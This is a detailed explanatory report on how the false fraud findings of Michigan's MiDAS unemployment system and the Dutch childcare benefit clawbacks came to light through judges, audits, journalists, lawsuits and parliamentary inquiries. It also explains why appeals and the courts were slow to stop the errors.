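Neither country established how many correct findings it set aside along with the wrong ones. In Michigan, some of the people whose wages the agency had averaged had presumably worked and hidden it, but the agency reversed those cases for lack of weekly records and did not estimate how many there were. Dutch officials had no reason to work out what a parent would have owed under fair rules and a fair procedure if the parent would receive at least €30,000 anyway.

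The figures also don't measure missed fraud. The UIA reviewed only cases in which it had already found fraud, so the count excludes claimants who lied without creating a mismatch in the records. The 1,462 findings it upheld in the first review could be most of the fraud in the state during those years or a small part of it. To find out, the agency would have needed to draw a random sample of all claims, flagged or not, and investigate each one using weekly wage records.

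The Dutch savings target was no substitute for such a sample, because it did not separate fraud from honest mistakes.

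## How did the errors come to light in Michigan?

By April 2014, appeal judges were overturning false fraud findings and blaming MiDAS, but each ruled on one claimant at a time. Legal clinics noticed a pattern in 2015, and the UIA switched off auto-adjudication that August after its staff raised concerns. The public learned how often the findings were wrong only in 2016, from a state audit in February and the agency's review in December.

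### The appeal judges

The earliest known warnings came from administrative law judges, who work for the state's hearing office, not the UIA. On 29 April 2014, Judge Winston Wheaton threw out the fraud finding against Robert Kester, the landscaping worker who had truthfully reported quitting his job. Wheaton wrote that the finding "resulted from a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". On 24 July, Judge Nancy Bondar dismissed another fraud allegation, citing "the MiDAS system's inability to read fact-finding information". The *Detroit Free Press* quoted both decisions in the 2017 article that Government Technology republished.

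The UIA was a party to these cases, so at least some of its staff knew what the judges were saying. At Kester's hearing, its representative conceded that Kester had committed no fraud. The agency accused Gregory Saltzman of fraud because he had not registered for work. In his case, a claims examiner told Judge Marten Garn that he, the examiner, could not find one of the agency's decisions. Garn wrote on 19 June 2014 that the evidence "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter". In August another judge restored benefits to Angelica Haney, a seasonal worker whose two dependents the agency had left out of its calculation. The agency could not find the original calculation because it predated MiDAS.

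Each ruling corrected one person's case. A "glitch" in a single file could have been a temporary problem with new software, and a judge who saw it could not tell how many claimants it affected. In the passages that the *Free Press* quoted, the judges also blamed lost or unreadable records. Fixing the records would have helped people like Kester, but MiDAS would still have averaged wages over the quarter and treated a failure to respond as fraud.

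Two lawyers for claimants, Jennifer Lord and John Philo, told the *Free Press* that the agency should have stopped the automated decisions more than a year before it did. "The drumbeat was loud in April of 2014," Lord said. They were speaking in 2017, when the outcome was known. A handful of decisions gave the agency, which alone had all the files, good reason to check a sample of cases, though they did not prove that most of the findings were false.

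Some judges may have noticed a pattern of errors. The claimants in the Cahoo lawsuit alleged that several judges had objected to the high rate of invalid fraud cases and to private messages in which the agency explained its findings to them. They also alleged that state officials then took those judges off fraud appeals. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described these allegations in 2018 but did not decide whether they were true.

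### Warnings inside the agency

Stephen Geskey, the head of the UIA's policy group, testified that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and kept raising the issue when nobody changed them. In his March 2021 ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, Judge Lawson could not establish whether Geskey had warned Steve Arwood, who ran the agency when it introduced MiDAS, or Sharon Moffet-Massey, who succeeded Arwood in April 2014, or both. Geskey was himself a defendant when he testified, and his account put him in a good light.

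Clayton Tierney, who led the MiDAS project, said that he and Geskey once looked into a complaint that the agency tended to call every overpayment fraud, and that they "did not find that to be the case". This may be consistent with Geskey's objection that the rules allowed a finding of fraud without proper evidence, since he could hold that view without knowing how many people had been wrongly found to have committed fraud.

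Moffet-Massey received updates on MiDAS every week or two and had the authority to change it. She testified that she had known of no "issues" with the system apart from "a hiccup here or there". Yet she said that the agency knew by 2013 or 2014 that its forms might be deficient, and she knew that it commonly decided cases because a claimant had not replied. The number of fraud cases had risen to about five times its old level, but that number alone could not show whether MiDAS was better at catching fraud, as the agency had bought it to be, or was accusing the wrong people.

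### Clinics, reporters and a federal lawsuit

Lawyers and advocates who represented claimants could compare cases. Steve Gray, a law professor at the University of Michigan, ran the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Project, a nonprofit that helped workers with their claims. In an August 2015 interview with Michigan Public, *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess*, he said that in his experience more than 90 percent of the accused were innocent. Almost every case he had seen reach a judge was dismissed, often because the agency then admitted that it had no evidence of fraud.

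Gray's figure came from people who had sought help, and they were probably more likely to be innocent than those who had not. His explanation of how the errors arose was more valuable than the percentage. He already blamed the unhelpful questionnaire and the automatic finding against anyone who did not reply. He also noticed that one claimant might receive five or six notices of ineligibility, each followed by a separate accusation of fraud.

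Gray contacted the UIA but received no response. He and a colleague sent a report to the U.S. Department of Labor and asked it to examine the system. By the time of the interview, his project had stopped accepting new clients because too many people were asking for help.

On 22 April 2015, the Sugar Law Center, a legal nonprofit in Detroit, sued state officials in federal court, according to Legal News. The United Auto Workers union and individual claimants joined it as plaintiffs. Fox Business' *Suit* reported that there were seven individual claimants. The case became known as *Zynda v. Arwood*, after the claimant Jennifer Zynda and Steve Arwood, who by then headed the state department above the UIA. Moffet-Massey was the other defendant.

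The plaintiffs said the agency's procedure was faulty, as well as its seven decisions. They alleged that the agency sometimes found fraud without sending a questionnaire, that it overlooked some replies, and that its notices never told people what they had supposedly lied about. Tony Paris, the center's lead attorney, told Michigan Public (2015) about a pregnant woman with a $20,000 fine. The agency first responded that officials had not yet seen the lawsuit, according to WDET's *Sugar Center Suing Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2015).

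The claimants in the Cahoo case later argued that Moffet-Massey should have acted sooner because of bad press, but Lawson noted that the only relevant articles in evidence dated from 2016 and 2017. However, two public radio stations and a national business channel had reported the main accusations in April 2015, more than three months before the shutdown. Moffet-Massey was a defendant in the lawsuit they were reporting on.

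The television station FOX 17 also began investigating individual cases in 2015. One of its sources was Deb Fragel, an advocate who accompanied claimants to their hearings. When auditors later published figures on the appeals, she told FOX 17, "This is what we were trying to tell the agency the whole time."

### The shutdown in August 2015

In early August 2015, Moffet-Massey ordered the agency to switch off auto-adjudication for fraud. She testified that employees had alerted her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. It was finding fraud in problems where she had not seen it before, such as a late filing or a failure to register for work. These problems would normally make a person ineligible for some payments, which the agency might ask them to repay, but they did not suggest that the person had lied.

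The agency's staff had recognised a pattern. It made no sense to treat this type of mistake as fraud, so they didn't need to know whether any particular claimant was honest. More than a year earlier, Judge Garn had said much the same about Saltzman's failure to register. Lawson does not mention whether anyone had told the director about that decision.

The claimants in the Cahoo case argued that she stopped only when the Labor Department told her to. Lawson rejected this because her earliest correspondence with the department on the subject dated from September. He also found no evidence against her account of the staff's warnings. The *Zynda* suit may still have influenced her, since it had been under way for over three months and the state later cited the shutdown in arguing that the suit should end.

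Switching off the automated decisions did nothing for the tens of thousands of people MiDAS had already accused. Through the autumn of 2015, the agency reconsidered only cases in which the claimant had appealed, according to a letter by Representative Sander Levin that The Hill reported. In September, Lord's law firm filed *Bauserman*, a class action in state court over seized tax refunds. In its PR Newswire announcement, *Class-Action Lawsuit Filed Against Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2015), the firm said it was suing for hundreds of workers. It expected thousands to join, according to Michigan Public's *Lawsuit says state illegally seized tax returns from workers* (2015).

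### The Labor Department's objection

On 4 September 2015 the U.S. Department of Labor sent Moffet-Massey the email that ruled out fraud determinations by an automated system. The department could insist on this because states run unemployment insurance under federal rules and use federal money to administer it.

Moffet-Massey had already turned the feature off, but she defended it. In her reply of 11 September, she wrote that staff had spent "countless hours" going through the manuals and had found no substantive limit on when a state could use auto-adjudication. Geskey drafted the reply for her. He had objected to the logic trees, but he could think the rules unwise and still believe that no regulation prohibited them. In November, the department formally found that Michigan's practice had violated federal regulations.

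Conceding in September that software was never allowed to decide these cases would have harmed the agency more than admitting a programming fault. It would have meant that every finding the software had made on its own was defective, including those against people who really had lied. It would also have helped the plaintiffs in *Zynda*. Whether this influenced the reply is unknown. Moffet-Massey later accepted that federal rules prohibit letting software decide these cases, but said that nobody had tried it before MiDAS and that her staff had no reason to think it was illegal.

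The department's objection concerned how the agency made its decisions. It did not reveal how many of them were wrong.

### The audits of 2016

Michigan's Auditor General, who examines state agencies on behalf of the legislature, published the first figures on errors in February 2016. Judges had upheld only 8 percent of the fraud findings that were appealed, and the backlog of appeals had peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. The agency could no longer treat rulings like Wheaton's and Bondar's as exceptions, because the figures showed they were part of a pattern.

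The UIA said that it generally agreed with the audit. In a statement to FOX 17, the agency focused on computer security and pointed out that nobody had breached the MiDAS servers. It also said that it had made the appeals process more efficient, but it did not address why judges were rejecting so many of its accusations.

A second audit, released on 21 April according to Detroit Free Press' *Ruling awaited on class-action suit against UI Agency*, examined how the agency treated claimants. FOX 17 reported that the auditors concluded the agency had to gather more information before finding fraud and explain its accusations better. This helped to explain why the fraud findings rarely survived an appeal, as the February audit had shown. Lord thought the state's response to the April audit amounted to admitting the flaws she was suing over.

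Lawson wrote in his 2021 ruling that CSG, the consulting firm managing the project, must have known about the problems by June 2015, "when the Auditor General published its report". However, the Michigan Auditor General's *Archive 2016* lists the MiDAS audit under February 2016, and news reports from the time agree. A report in June 2015 would have given the agency and its contractors official evidence of the pattern two months before the shutdown, but the first audit came six months after the shutdown, so it cannot have caused it.

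The claimants in the Cahoo case cited an August 2015 Auditor General's report that supposedly contained the 93 percent error rate. The federal appeals court relied on that figure in 2019 and attributed it to the Auditor General. Later that year the claimants' lawyers conceded that the state had never produced such a report and that they had taken the number from news articles. The figure came from the UIA's own review, which the agency did not complete until late 2016.

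### Levin's campaign for a full review

The February audit covered only people who had appealed. Most people accused of fraud had not, and the agency was still collecting money from them. Levin, the senior Democrat on the House committee responsible for unemployment insurance, said in FOX 17's *Congressman calls on Snyder to review unemployment fraud cases* (2016) that he had learned of the problem from the audit. In April he wrote to Governor Rick Snyder, a Republican, and asked the state to review every fraud finding the computer had made and to repay anyone it had wrongly penalised.

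The agency's spokesman, Ken Silfven, told FOX 17 that "the agency never was in violation of federal law" and that no claimant had been denied due process. The Labor Department had formally found the opposite five months earlier. Silfven also claimed that the auditors had confirmed that the agency complied with federal standards, but the Auditor General's office told the station that the agency did not fully comply when it explained to people what they had done wrong.

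Snyder's office argued that state law prevented the agency from reopening cases more than a year old. That limit would have excluded nearly all of the automated decisions within months. Levin replied that, according to the Labor Department, the limit did not apply to cases the state had not handled under federal rules (Michigan Public's *Rep. Levin* (2016)). He said in WDET's *Levin* (2016) that the department had directed Michigan to re-examine all of the roughly 60,000 cases. WDET reported that Michigan stood to lose $100 million in federal funding if it refused.

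The state said that people had decided every fraud case since August 2015, but Philo, the Sugar Law Center's director, said that it "continues to auto-adjudicate fraud cases". He had seen dozens of hearings at which the official who had signed off on the accusation could find no basis for it. Because the backlog of appeals was so large, some of those accusations may have been made before August 2015. But the agency accused Blanche Jackson of Detroit in 2016, and billed her $4,000 even after she won her appeal. Her case suggests that adding staff had not made the accusations or the billing reliable, though it doesn't prove that software was still making the decisions.

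Michigan legislators held hearings that spring, and the UIA began to review old cases. The results, made public in December 2016, showed that the agency had reversed 93 percent of the findings it reviewed. The earlier audit's figures covered only appeals, so a defender of MiDAS could discount them. The review was not limited to appeals, and it was conducted by the agency that had made the findings.

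Levin called the error rate "outrageous" and demanded that the state review the rest, Michigan Public reported. On 5 January 2017 Wanda Stokes, whose department oversaw the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (UIA), moved Moffet-Massey to other work, according to the Associated Press (2017). The next day the agency announced that it was reviewing the remaining cases and had already finished about 7,000 of them. Snyder signed a law the following week that prohibits the agency from finding fraud without human verification. Democrats in the legislature accused him of waiting too long.

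### How *Zynda* ended

Meanwhile, the lawsuit *Zynda et al v. Zimmer et al* had been moving slowly through the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Judge Robert Cleland issued his main ruling on 29 March 2016. The plaintiffs wanted him to order the state to return seized wages and tax refunds, but the Eleventh Amendment to the U.S. Constitution generally prevents federal courts from making a state pay for past wrongs. He could still order officials to follow the Constitution in future, so he let the case continue for that purpose. The state had not yet challenged the central claim, that its procedure denied people due process.

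Before that ruling, the state had also filed a motion arguing that the case was moot because the state had stopped using MiDAS to decide fraud cases. In a May order in *Zynda et al v. Zimmer et al* (2016), Cleland, of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, warned that the argument faced "significant hurdles". The plaintiffs were also complaining about the questionnaires and the uninformative notices, which an agency could send with or without automated decisions.

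On 11 January 2017, a month after the review results became public, Cleland ordered the state to stop collecting from anyone it had found guilty of fraud during the MiDAS period. The state could resume collecting from a claimant only after staff had individually reviewed the case, upheld the finding and sent a new notice. The Associated Press (2017) reported that both sides had agreed to the order the week before. Cleland had no power to make the state refund what it had already taken.

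The parties settled in early February. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said it had promised to send fraud determinations by both post and email, make all reasonable attempts to contact claimants, write clearer forms, and delay collection while an appeal was pending. The agency described these as reforms it had been making since 2015, but David Blanchard, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, presented them as a change. Nobody should lose money "without first having some basic due process rights", he said in Hector's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims*, "and that's what was happening."

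Because the case ended in a settlement, Cleland never ruled on whether the procedure was unconstitutional. The March 2016 ruling decided only which claims could go ahead, assuming the plaintiffs' allegations were true, although Lawson later wrote that the court had "found flaws" in the system.

The settlement led to a review of cases that had not been reviewed on appeal, including Patti Jo Cahoo's. On 4 January 2017, weeks after the agency disclosed the 93 percent figure, it asked a bankruptcy court not to cancel her debt, arguing that she had committed fraud. About a month later, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the agency sent her a new decision under the settlement that reversed the fraud finding.

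## How did the errors come to light in the Netherlands?

A lawyer for the Eindhoven parents spent much of 2016 asking for an outside investigation, and the National Ombudsman published one in August 2017. Ministers thought the problem was limited to a single childminding agency until the spring of 2019, when journalists' questions led the Finance Ministry to recheck its evidence. The data protection authority published its account of the risk classification model in July 2020, almost two years after the harsh clawbacks had become national news.

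### Early warnings

Parents had complained to politicians long before that. Lodewijk Asscher, the social affairs minister, received letters from and on behalf of clients of the bankrupt agency De Appelbloesem in December 2013 and June 2014. That same month, the childcare spokespeople of four parties got an email about people who had to repay €150,000. According to a speaker in a later debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, two of the parties put questions to the government.

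Eric Wiebes, the junior finance minister from 2014 to 2017, came close to discovering the problem himself. In January 2016 he wrote on a document about De Parel, another childcare organisation whose clients faced full repayment, that he still thought it reasonable to collect only the contribution the clients had not paid. Members of parliament and others had made him suspicious, so he called in the officials handling the case. They told him about so much misconduct by parents that he dropped his doubts, according to Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), the original Dutch report of the first parliamentary inquiry.

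Officials probably showed him slides reporting that 87 percent of De Parel's parents had no right to the benefit. This figure was weak evidence of fraud, because the all-or-nothing rule also disqualified parents over small shortfalls.

### Eva González Pérez's complaint

Eva González Pérez represented parents who had used Dadim, the Eindhoven agency in the case known as CAF 11. She first tried to resolve the matter with the tax authority, then turned to the Ombudsman, who referred her to the authority's complaints department. She went back to him in March 2016 because she was making no progress, and he referred her to the same department again.

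Her complaint began with the slow handling of seven objections she had filed for three clients. According to *Geen powerplay maar fair play*, the report by the Ombudsman's investigators (van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017), she also pointed out that the Benefits division had stopped the benefit of all 232 parents at the agency. The Ombudsman opened an investigation in November 2016. The division's director informed his superior at once, but Wiebes testified that nobody told him until the report came out nine months later.

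### Sandra Palmen's memo

Soon after the Ombudsman announced his investigation, the division's managers asked Sandra Palmen, their new legal coordinator, to study the Eindhoven case. Palmen now oversees the compensation of parents as a junior minister. On 8 March 2017 the Council of State ruled for one of the parents, finding that the division had been careless and had broken the rules for suspending a benefit. Palmen discussed the ruling in a memo to management five days later.

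She called the division's conduct *laakbaar*, or reprehensible, because it had stopped benefits for some 300 people on the wrong legal basis and without proper reasons, and had left objections unaddressed for two years. She advised the managers to uphold González Pérez's complaint, offer compensation and rethink how the division worked.

The managers discussed the memo the next day. Gerard Blankestijn, the director, testified that they had not discussed its substance and that they read the court's ruling differently. They invited González Pérez to talks in April and May. She expected a solution, but the officials wanted more documents from each parent, which Palmen said went against her advice. González Pérez broke off the talks and contacted Pieter Omtzigt, a Christian Democratic member of parliament.

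Blankestijn said the memo should have gone into the archive with the minutes, but nobody put it there. Officials did not mention it when they briefed Wiebes and his successor, Menno Snel, on the Ombudsman's report. Blankestijn did not find this strange, because he thought the division was already doing what both Palmen and the Ombudsman had advised. Wiebes found the proposed response to the Ombudsman too apologetic. But he might have thought differently if he had known that the division's own legal adviser agreed with the criticism.

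### The Ombudsman's report

The Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, published the report on 9 August 2017. By law, the division should have asked parents for documents, reminded those who did not respond, suspended payments if it had a concrete reason for doubt, and ended the benefit only after establishing that a parent was not entitled to it. Instead it decided to end the benefit first and asked for documents afterwards, skipping the reminder and the suspension. The division said that parents might otherwise have fabricated evidence. Van Zutphen did not accept this, because parents could forge documents at any stage.

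Parents who sent in their papers then had trouble finding out what was wrong with them, because the letters did not say which documents were missing. The division gave nobody a second chance to supply the missing documents. Parents filed 390 objections, and the division missed the legal deadline in 41 percent of them, by an average of 18 months.

Applying again did not help either. The benefit ended on 1 September 2014, and the computer rejected new applications starting on that date. The division said it would have accepted one starting on 2 September, but González Pérez disputed this. The division had deliberately not told parents about this option because it doubted that they had been entitled to the benefit.

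Van Zutphen wrote that the division had in effect declared all 232 parents guilty in advance, and recommended that it apologise to and compensate them. But he had an incomplete picture of the case. Van den Berg and colleagues dated the decision to stop the benefits to July 2014, after officials had inspected Dadim's books, but managers had made it in April, before the inspection. Van den Berg and colleagues also accepted that the division had good reason to check the parents. Their report therefore showed that the procedure was bad, but left open whether the suspicion had any basis.

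### Why ministers saw only one case

Wiebes thought the tax authority's proposed response was a rather one-sided *mea culpa*. On 8 September 2017 officials sent him a note on the legal consequences of apologising to citizens (Ministerie van Financiën, *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang de juridische gevolgen van excuses aan burgers*, 2017). He replied that he did not oppose apologies, but that the authority should not be too humble.

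A week later Wiebes answered questions from Omtzigt, who had asked whether the sudden stop had caused anyone unnecessary harm. He said there was no sign of this, although the Ombudsman had described families in serious financial trouble. Wiebes later called his answer "idiotic".

Snel took over in October 2017 and agreed to apologise only to parents who turned out to have been entitled to the benefit. Officials had assured both ministers that the division no longer stopped benefits for whole groups. In 2018 the Belastingdienst, the tax authority, admitted that before stopping the parents' benefit it should have established whether they were entitled to it. Snel and the authority's director general, Jaap Uijlenbroek, still regarded Eindhoven as an isolated case.

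The Ombudsman's foreword contained a clue that Eindhoven was not an isolated case. He had already investigated the division for making 3,745 families wait three to six months for another child benefit in 2015, and he called the similarity between the two cases worrying. Uijlenbroek testified that he could have asked whether there were more cases like Eindhoven, but had not.

The poor flow of information affected other decisions too. Tamara van Ark, the junior minister responsible for childcare policy, was considering whether the government should pay childcare providers directly. Her officials favoured this because it would reduce clawbacks. Snel wanted to keep the existing benefit and told her that the Benefits division was the best-run part of the tax authority. She gave up the plan in April 2018 without knowing what was in the Ombudsman's report or understanding the problem with the all-or-nothing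 rule. Her director of childcare had read the report and been shocked by it, but had not told her. The director had been in the job for two years before she first spoke to the director of the Benefits division.

### The journalists' questions

RTL Nieuws and *Trouw* brought the Eindhoven case to a national audience in September 2018. The following month Snel apologised to the parents and to parliament. In a debate during that parliamentary year, a member of the Tweede Kamer said there had been six sets of questions, a report from the Ombudsman, another from the Children's Ombudsman and a cancelled debate before the authority apologised.

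In March 2019 Snel promised an audit of the other cases that CAF, the anti-fraud team, had handled. Omtzigt kept asking about them, and in May officials compared Eindhoven with a case called CAF 16. There, too, the division had stopped benefits at once, left parents guessing which documents were missing and failed to give the courts all the relevant papers. But the officials wrote that many of the parents in CAF 16 turned out to have committed fraud. Because the same unfair procedure could also affect a group with many guilty parents, it was easier for officials to believe that it worked.

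On 28 May 2019 journalists from RTL Nieuws and *Trouw* asked the ministry whether there had been fraud at Dadim and when the tips about it had arrived. To answer them, officials put together a chronology and discovered that the tax authority had wrongly claimed that the municipal health service sent tips about the agency in 2013, and that the authority had misinformed parliament about this. The next day the two outlets reported that the authority had used fake evidence.

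Until then, the ministry had believed that the division had made procedural mistakes but had been right to stop the benefits. On 4 June Uijlenbroek concluded that the parents were right and told Snel so. More than two years earlier, Palmen had recommended compensating them. Snel met some of the parents a week after Uijlenbroek reached his conclusion, and testified that he might have acted sooner if he had met them sooner.

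### What the government kept back

On 5 June 2019 officials gave Snel fact sheets that mentioned Palmen's memo. They also reported that the staff who checked the Eindhoven parents' papers had been ordered to be very critical: "We had to find something." Both points were missing from the version he received two days later. The Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag could not establish who was responsible for leaving out the memo.

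Omtzigt asked for internal documents that summer, and Snel refused. The cabinet held that papers written for internal deliberation should stay out of political debate. Critics called this the "Rutte doctrine", after Prime Minister Mark Rutte, who defended it by arguing that officials must be able to advise ministers freely before a decision. The parliamentary committee agreed that this could be a legitimate reason to withhold an official's personal opinions, but found that the government often applied it too broadly.

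The journalists had also filed a large freedom of information request in July. Rutte's officials advised him to back Snel in missing the legal deadline, even if the ministry had to pay a penalty. According to the committee, the government sometimes withheld or delayed information to get the legal or political result it wanted, including when it compiled files for court cases.

Meanwhile the tax authority kept collecting debts. By August it knew of 8,405 parents in the other CAF cases, of whom 4,527 owed it money. Officials advised Snel against a general pause, partly because it might look like an admission that things had gone wrong in those cases too. He followed their advice until November, when he agreed to a pause after Omtzigt and two other members, Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party and Helma Lodders, had put forward a motion demanding one.

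Ministers also learned late that officials were labelling parents as culpable debtors. Officials had told Snel in February 2018 that people with the intent or gross negligence label could live at subsistence level for years, but he learned little about how the label was assigned. In August 2019 the Socialist Party gave him a "black book" based on 280 complaints, some of which concerned the label. Parliament asked for details, and when Snel got a fuller explanation in October, he wrote that it sent shivers down his spine.

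His successor, Alexandra van Huffelen, had a sample of the labels checked. In December 2020 she reported that 94 percent of the sample did not meet current standards. A label could fail just because officials had not recorded their reasons properly or had not explained them to the parent, so the figure does not mean that 94 percent of those parents had acted in good faith.

### The Donner committee

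In May 2019 Snel appointed an advisory committee under Piet Hein Donner, who had been a minister and head of the Council of State. He wanted advice on the CAF cases after a new court ruling on the all-or-nothing rule. In June he decided that the Eindhoven parents deserved compensation, but he left the committee to work out how to compensate them. The State Advocate had warned that paying them immediately might set a precedent for others whom the division had treated the same way.

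On 14 November 2019, Donner's committee reported on Eindhoven. It found institutional bias, which went further than the Ombudsman's criticism because it concerned how officials had viewed the parents as well as the procedure they had used. That month, a former employee who had handled objections between 2014 and 2016 wrote to parliament that he had repeatedly warned his supervisor about the unfair treatment of parents.

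In its final report of March 2020, the committee recommended compensating parents in similar cases. Critics thought the committee had been too lenient towards the Council of State, which Donner had led while the court was upholding full clawbacks. The ministry never gave the committee Palmen's memo. The division's director at the time said the committee had not wanted the ministry to send documents it had not requested. Government auditors received the memo three days before publishing their own report on the CAF cases, and did not mention it.

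Parliament got the memo on 20 October 2020, after Omtzigt had asked for it, but without the most important passages. Someone read out the missing legal advice at a public hearing, and Parliament then received the full text on 4 December, almost four years after Palmen wrote it.

### Nationality data and the risk model

Suspicions about the use of nationality arose before the public knew about the model. González Pérez wanted to discuss nationality in her talks with the tax authority in 2017, and Snel asked the Donner committee to look at the use of nationality data. But the Eindhoven case could not have revealed the model, because it had started with tips.

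Van Huffelen sent parliament the data protection authority's findings, including those on the model's use of Dutch citizenship as an indicator, on 17 July 2020, according to Ministerie van Financiën (2021). By then the Ombudsman had reported, the Council of State had abandoned the all-or-nothing rule, and the cabinet had decided to compensate parents. The model therefore played little part in exposing the affair, though it later became one of its best-known features.

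The Dutch privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had found serious violations but imposed no penalty at first. Its spokesman told Computable, a trade publication, that the regulator needed more time and lacked the staff. On 7 December 2021 it fined the Minister of Finance €2.75 million, finding that the Benefits division had processed personal data without a lawful basis. This breached Articles 5 and 6 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and the Dutch law that preceded it.

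Besides the model, the fine covered the division's records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities. The division kept these until June 2020, although a second nationality had no bearing on the right to childcare benefit. According to Computable, it should have deleted them in January 2014. Keeping the records was a separate violation from using the citizenship indicator.

On 12 April 2022, the regulator imposed a second fine, of €3.7 million, over the fraud blacklist FSV. The grounds included lack of a legal basis, inaccurate data and poor security, according to Holla's *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023), a law firm's timeline of privacy cases. Between November 2013 and February 2020, the tax authority had processed data on at least 244,273 people and 30,000 business owners in FSV.

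The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that staff also consulted the list when they built risk models. Such models might have learned to flag people officials had distrusted, whether or not they had done anything wrong. According to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the regulator blamed years of carelessness, negligence and discriminatory practice by the tax authority, the ministry's top officials and the minister.

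### The inquiries and the cabinet's resignation

Parliament set up a committee in July 2020 to carry out its first inquiry and asked for a report before Christmas. To keep the work manageable, it limited the inquiry mainly to what ministers and senior officials had known and done. The committee questioned them under oath in November. Renske Leijten, who had pressed Snel to stop collecting debts, was a member.

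The committee published its report on 17 December. It concluded that parents had not stood a chance for years, and that the government had repeatedly given parliament late, incomplete or incorrect information. It also found that the warnings had led to so little because officials usually presented a problem as belonging to one agency, such as De Appelbloesem, De Parel or Dadim, and ministers did not ask how widespread it was. Two ministries also shared responsibility for the benefit, so each could wait for the other to change the rules.

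Several ministers blamed their officials. Wiebes and his predecessor, Frans Weekers, spoke of a "layer of clay" in the tax authority that kept bad news from reaching the top. This claim made their own inaction easier to excuse, but the history of Palmen's memo supports it to some extent. So does a 2019 note about 93,000 old debts, totalling €192 million, that carried the label "intent or gross negligence". The officials who wrote the note proposed telling Snel about these debts, but he could not say whether anyone had told him.

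Five days after the report was published, the cabinet acknowledged the report's "shocking picture" in a letter to parliament from the Ministerie van Financiën (2020). Rutte sent the full response, Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021), on 15 January 2021. The cabinet resigned the same day, two months before a scheduled election.

Parliament's second inquiry, unlike its first, covered risk profiles. It published *Blind voor mens en recht* only in 2024, three years after the cabinet fell.

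The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has supervised the tax authority more closely since mid-2024, according to its *BSN in betalingskenmerken en vorderingsnummers* (2026). In August 2025 it asked for a plan to test the tools the tax authority uses to select people for checks, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025). One of the standards for these tests is Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person.

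## Why did appeals and courts not stop the errors sooner?

In Michigan, most people MiDAS accused never appealed, and many learned of the accusation only after the appeal deadline had passed. The judges who heard appeals could correct only one case at a time. Dutch parents challenged the all-or-nothing rule in court, but the highest court for benefit disputes upheld it until October 2019.

### Notices that claimants did not see

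Michigan claimants had 30 days to appeal, so they had to see the notice in time. But MiDAS often accused people long after they had last dealt with the agency. The fraud finding against Patti Jo Cahoo appeared in her online account almost two years after her benefits ended. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, she admitted deleting some of the agency's emails and neglecting the letters in her account because she was no longer seeking benefits. She learned how much she owed from her credit report while considering bankruptcy.

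Cahoo knew she was responsible for checking the account. But few people would keep checking a benefits account two years after their last payment, especially if the emails did not mention fraud.

Paper letters could also fail to reach people. Kristen Mendyk had moved, and between December 2014 and October 2016 the post office returned several letters the agency had sent her, including one that demanded $30,080. She too was responsible for keeping her address up to date. But the agency had found her employer to garnish her wages, so it had another way to reach her.

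The notices also did not mention that a claimant with a good reason could appeal late. Michelle Davison won a late appeal in 2017, but someone who relied on the notice would have thought it was too late to try. David Blanchard, a lawyer for claimants, said many people may not have realised they could appeal at all, according to The Guardian's *Michigan unemployment agency made 20,000 false fraud accusations* (2016).

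### How few cases reached a judge

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency counted 67,739 fraud cases from the MiDAS period, of which 4,955, or about 7 percent, had been through an appeal. The cases involved 49,910 people, so even if every appeal came from a different person, fewer than one in ten had a case settled on appeal.

When the agency finally reviewed the cases that had not been appealed, it reversed 43,928 of them, almost nine times the number of cases that appeals had settled. It could easily have mistaken the lack of appeals for acceptance.

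An administrative law judge could overturn the finding in a particular case, as several did in 2014, but the ruling did not oblige the agency to look for the same fault in other files. The agency also did not have to act on how often it lost. As a party to every appeal, it could have counted the results itself, but the state's Auditor General published that count in 2016.

### Lawsuits that came too late

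A lawsuit against the whole procedure could achieve more than an individual appeal, but the first one, *Zynda*, began 18 months after MiDAS went live. The judge issued his main ruling seven months after the agency had switched off the automated findings. The *Bauserman* and *Cahoo* suits began after the shutdown, so they could only help people the agency had already accused.

*Cahoo* also shows how long such a case can take. The plaintiffs sued in 2017 on twelve counts. By December 2020, earlier rulings and an appeal had left one count, and the contractors, FAST and CSG, were arguing for the first time that the court had no jurisdiction. They argued, among other things, that Cahoo, Mendyk and Khadija Cole could not sue because they had not disclosed the claim when they went bankrupt. Judge Lawson let the case continue but wanted more facts on this point. A debt to the agency could thus help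 drive someone into bankruptcy, which could then endanger their right to sue over how the agency had imposed the debt.

Getting evidence is another obstacle. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) reports that many lawsuits over AI and other automated systems end before trial because the other side controls the decisive evidence. To get access, claimants must show why they need the evidence, which is difficult if they have not seen it. Courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of 24 disputes over the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence.

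Defendants in these cases often argue that people made the decision and the software played only a minor part. FAST and CSG argued this too, and the best evidence against them was the log in which MiDAS marked its own steps as "batch". A claimant at an ordinary appeal hearing, perhaps without a lawyer, was unlikely to know that the log existed.

### Why the Council of State accepted the all-or-nothing rule

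A Dutch parent who disagreed with a clawback first had to file an objection with the Benefits division, then go to a district court, and finally appeal to the Council of State. This took so long that the Council was still ruling in 2016 on benefits from before 2010. Between 2008 and 2020 it decided 1,591 childcare benefit cases, about 1,000 of them involving parents whose benefit the division had set to zero.

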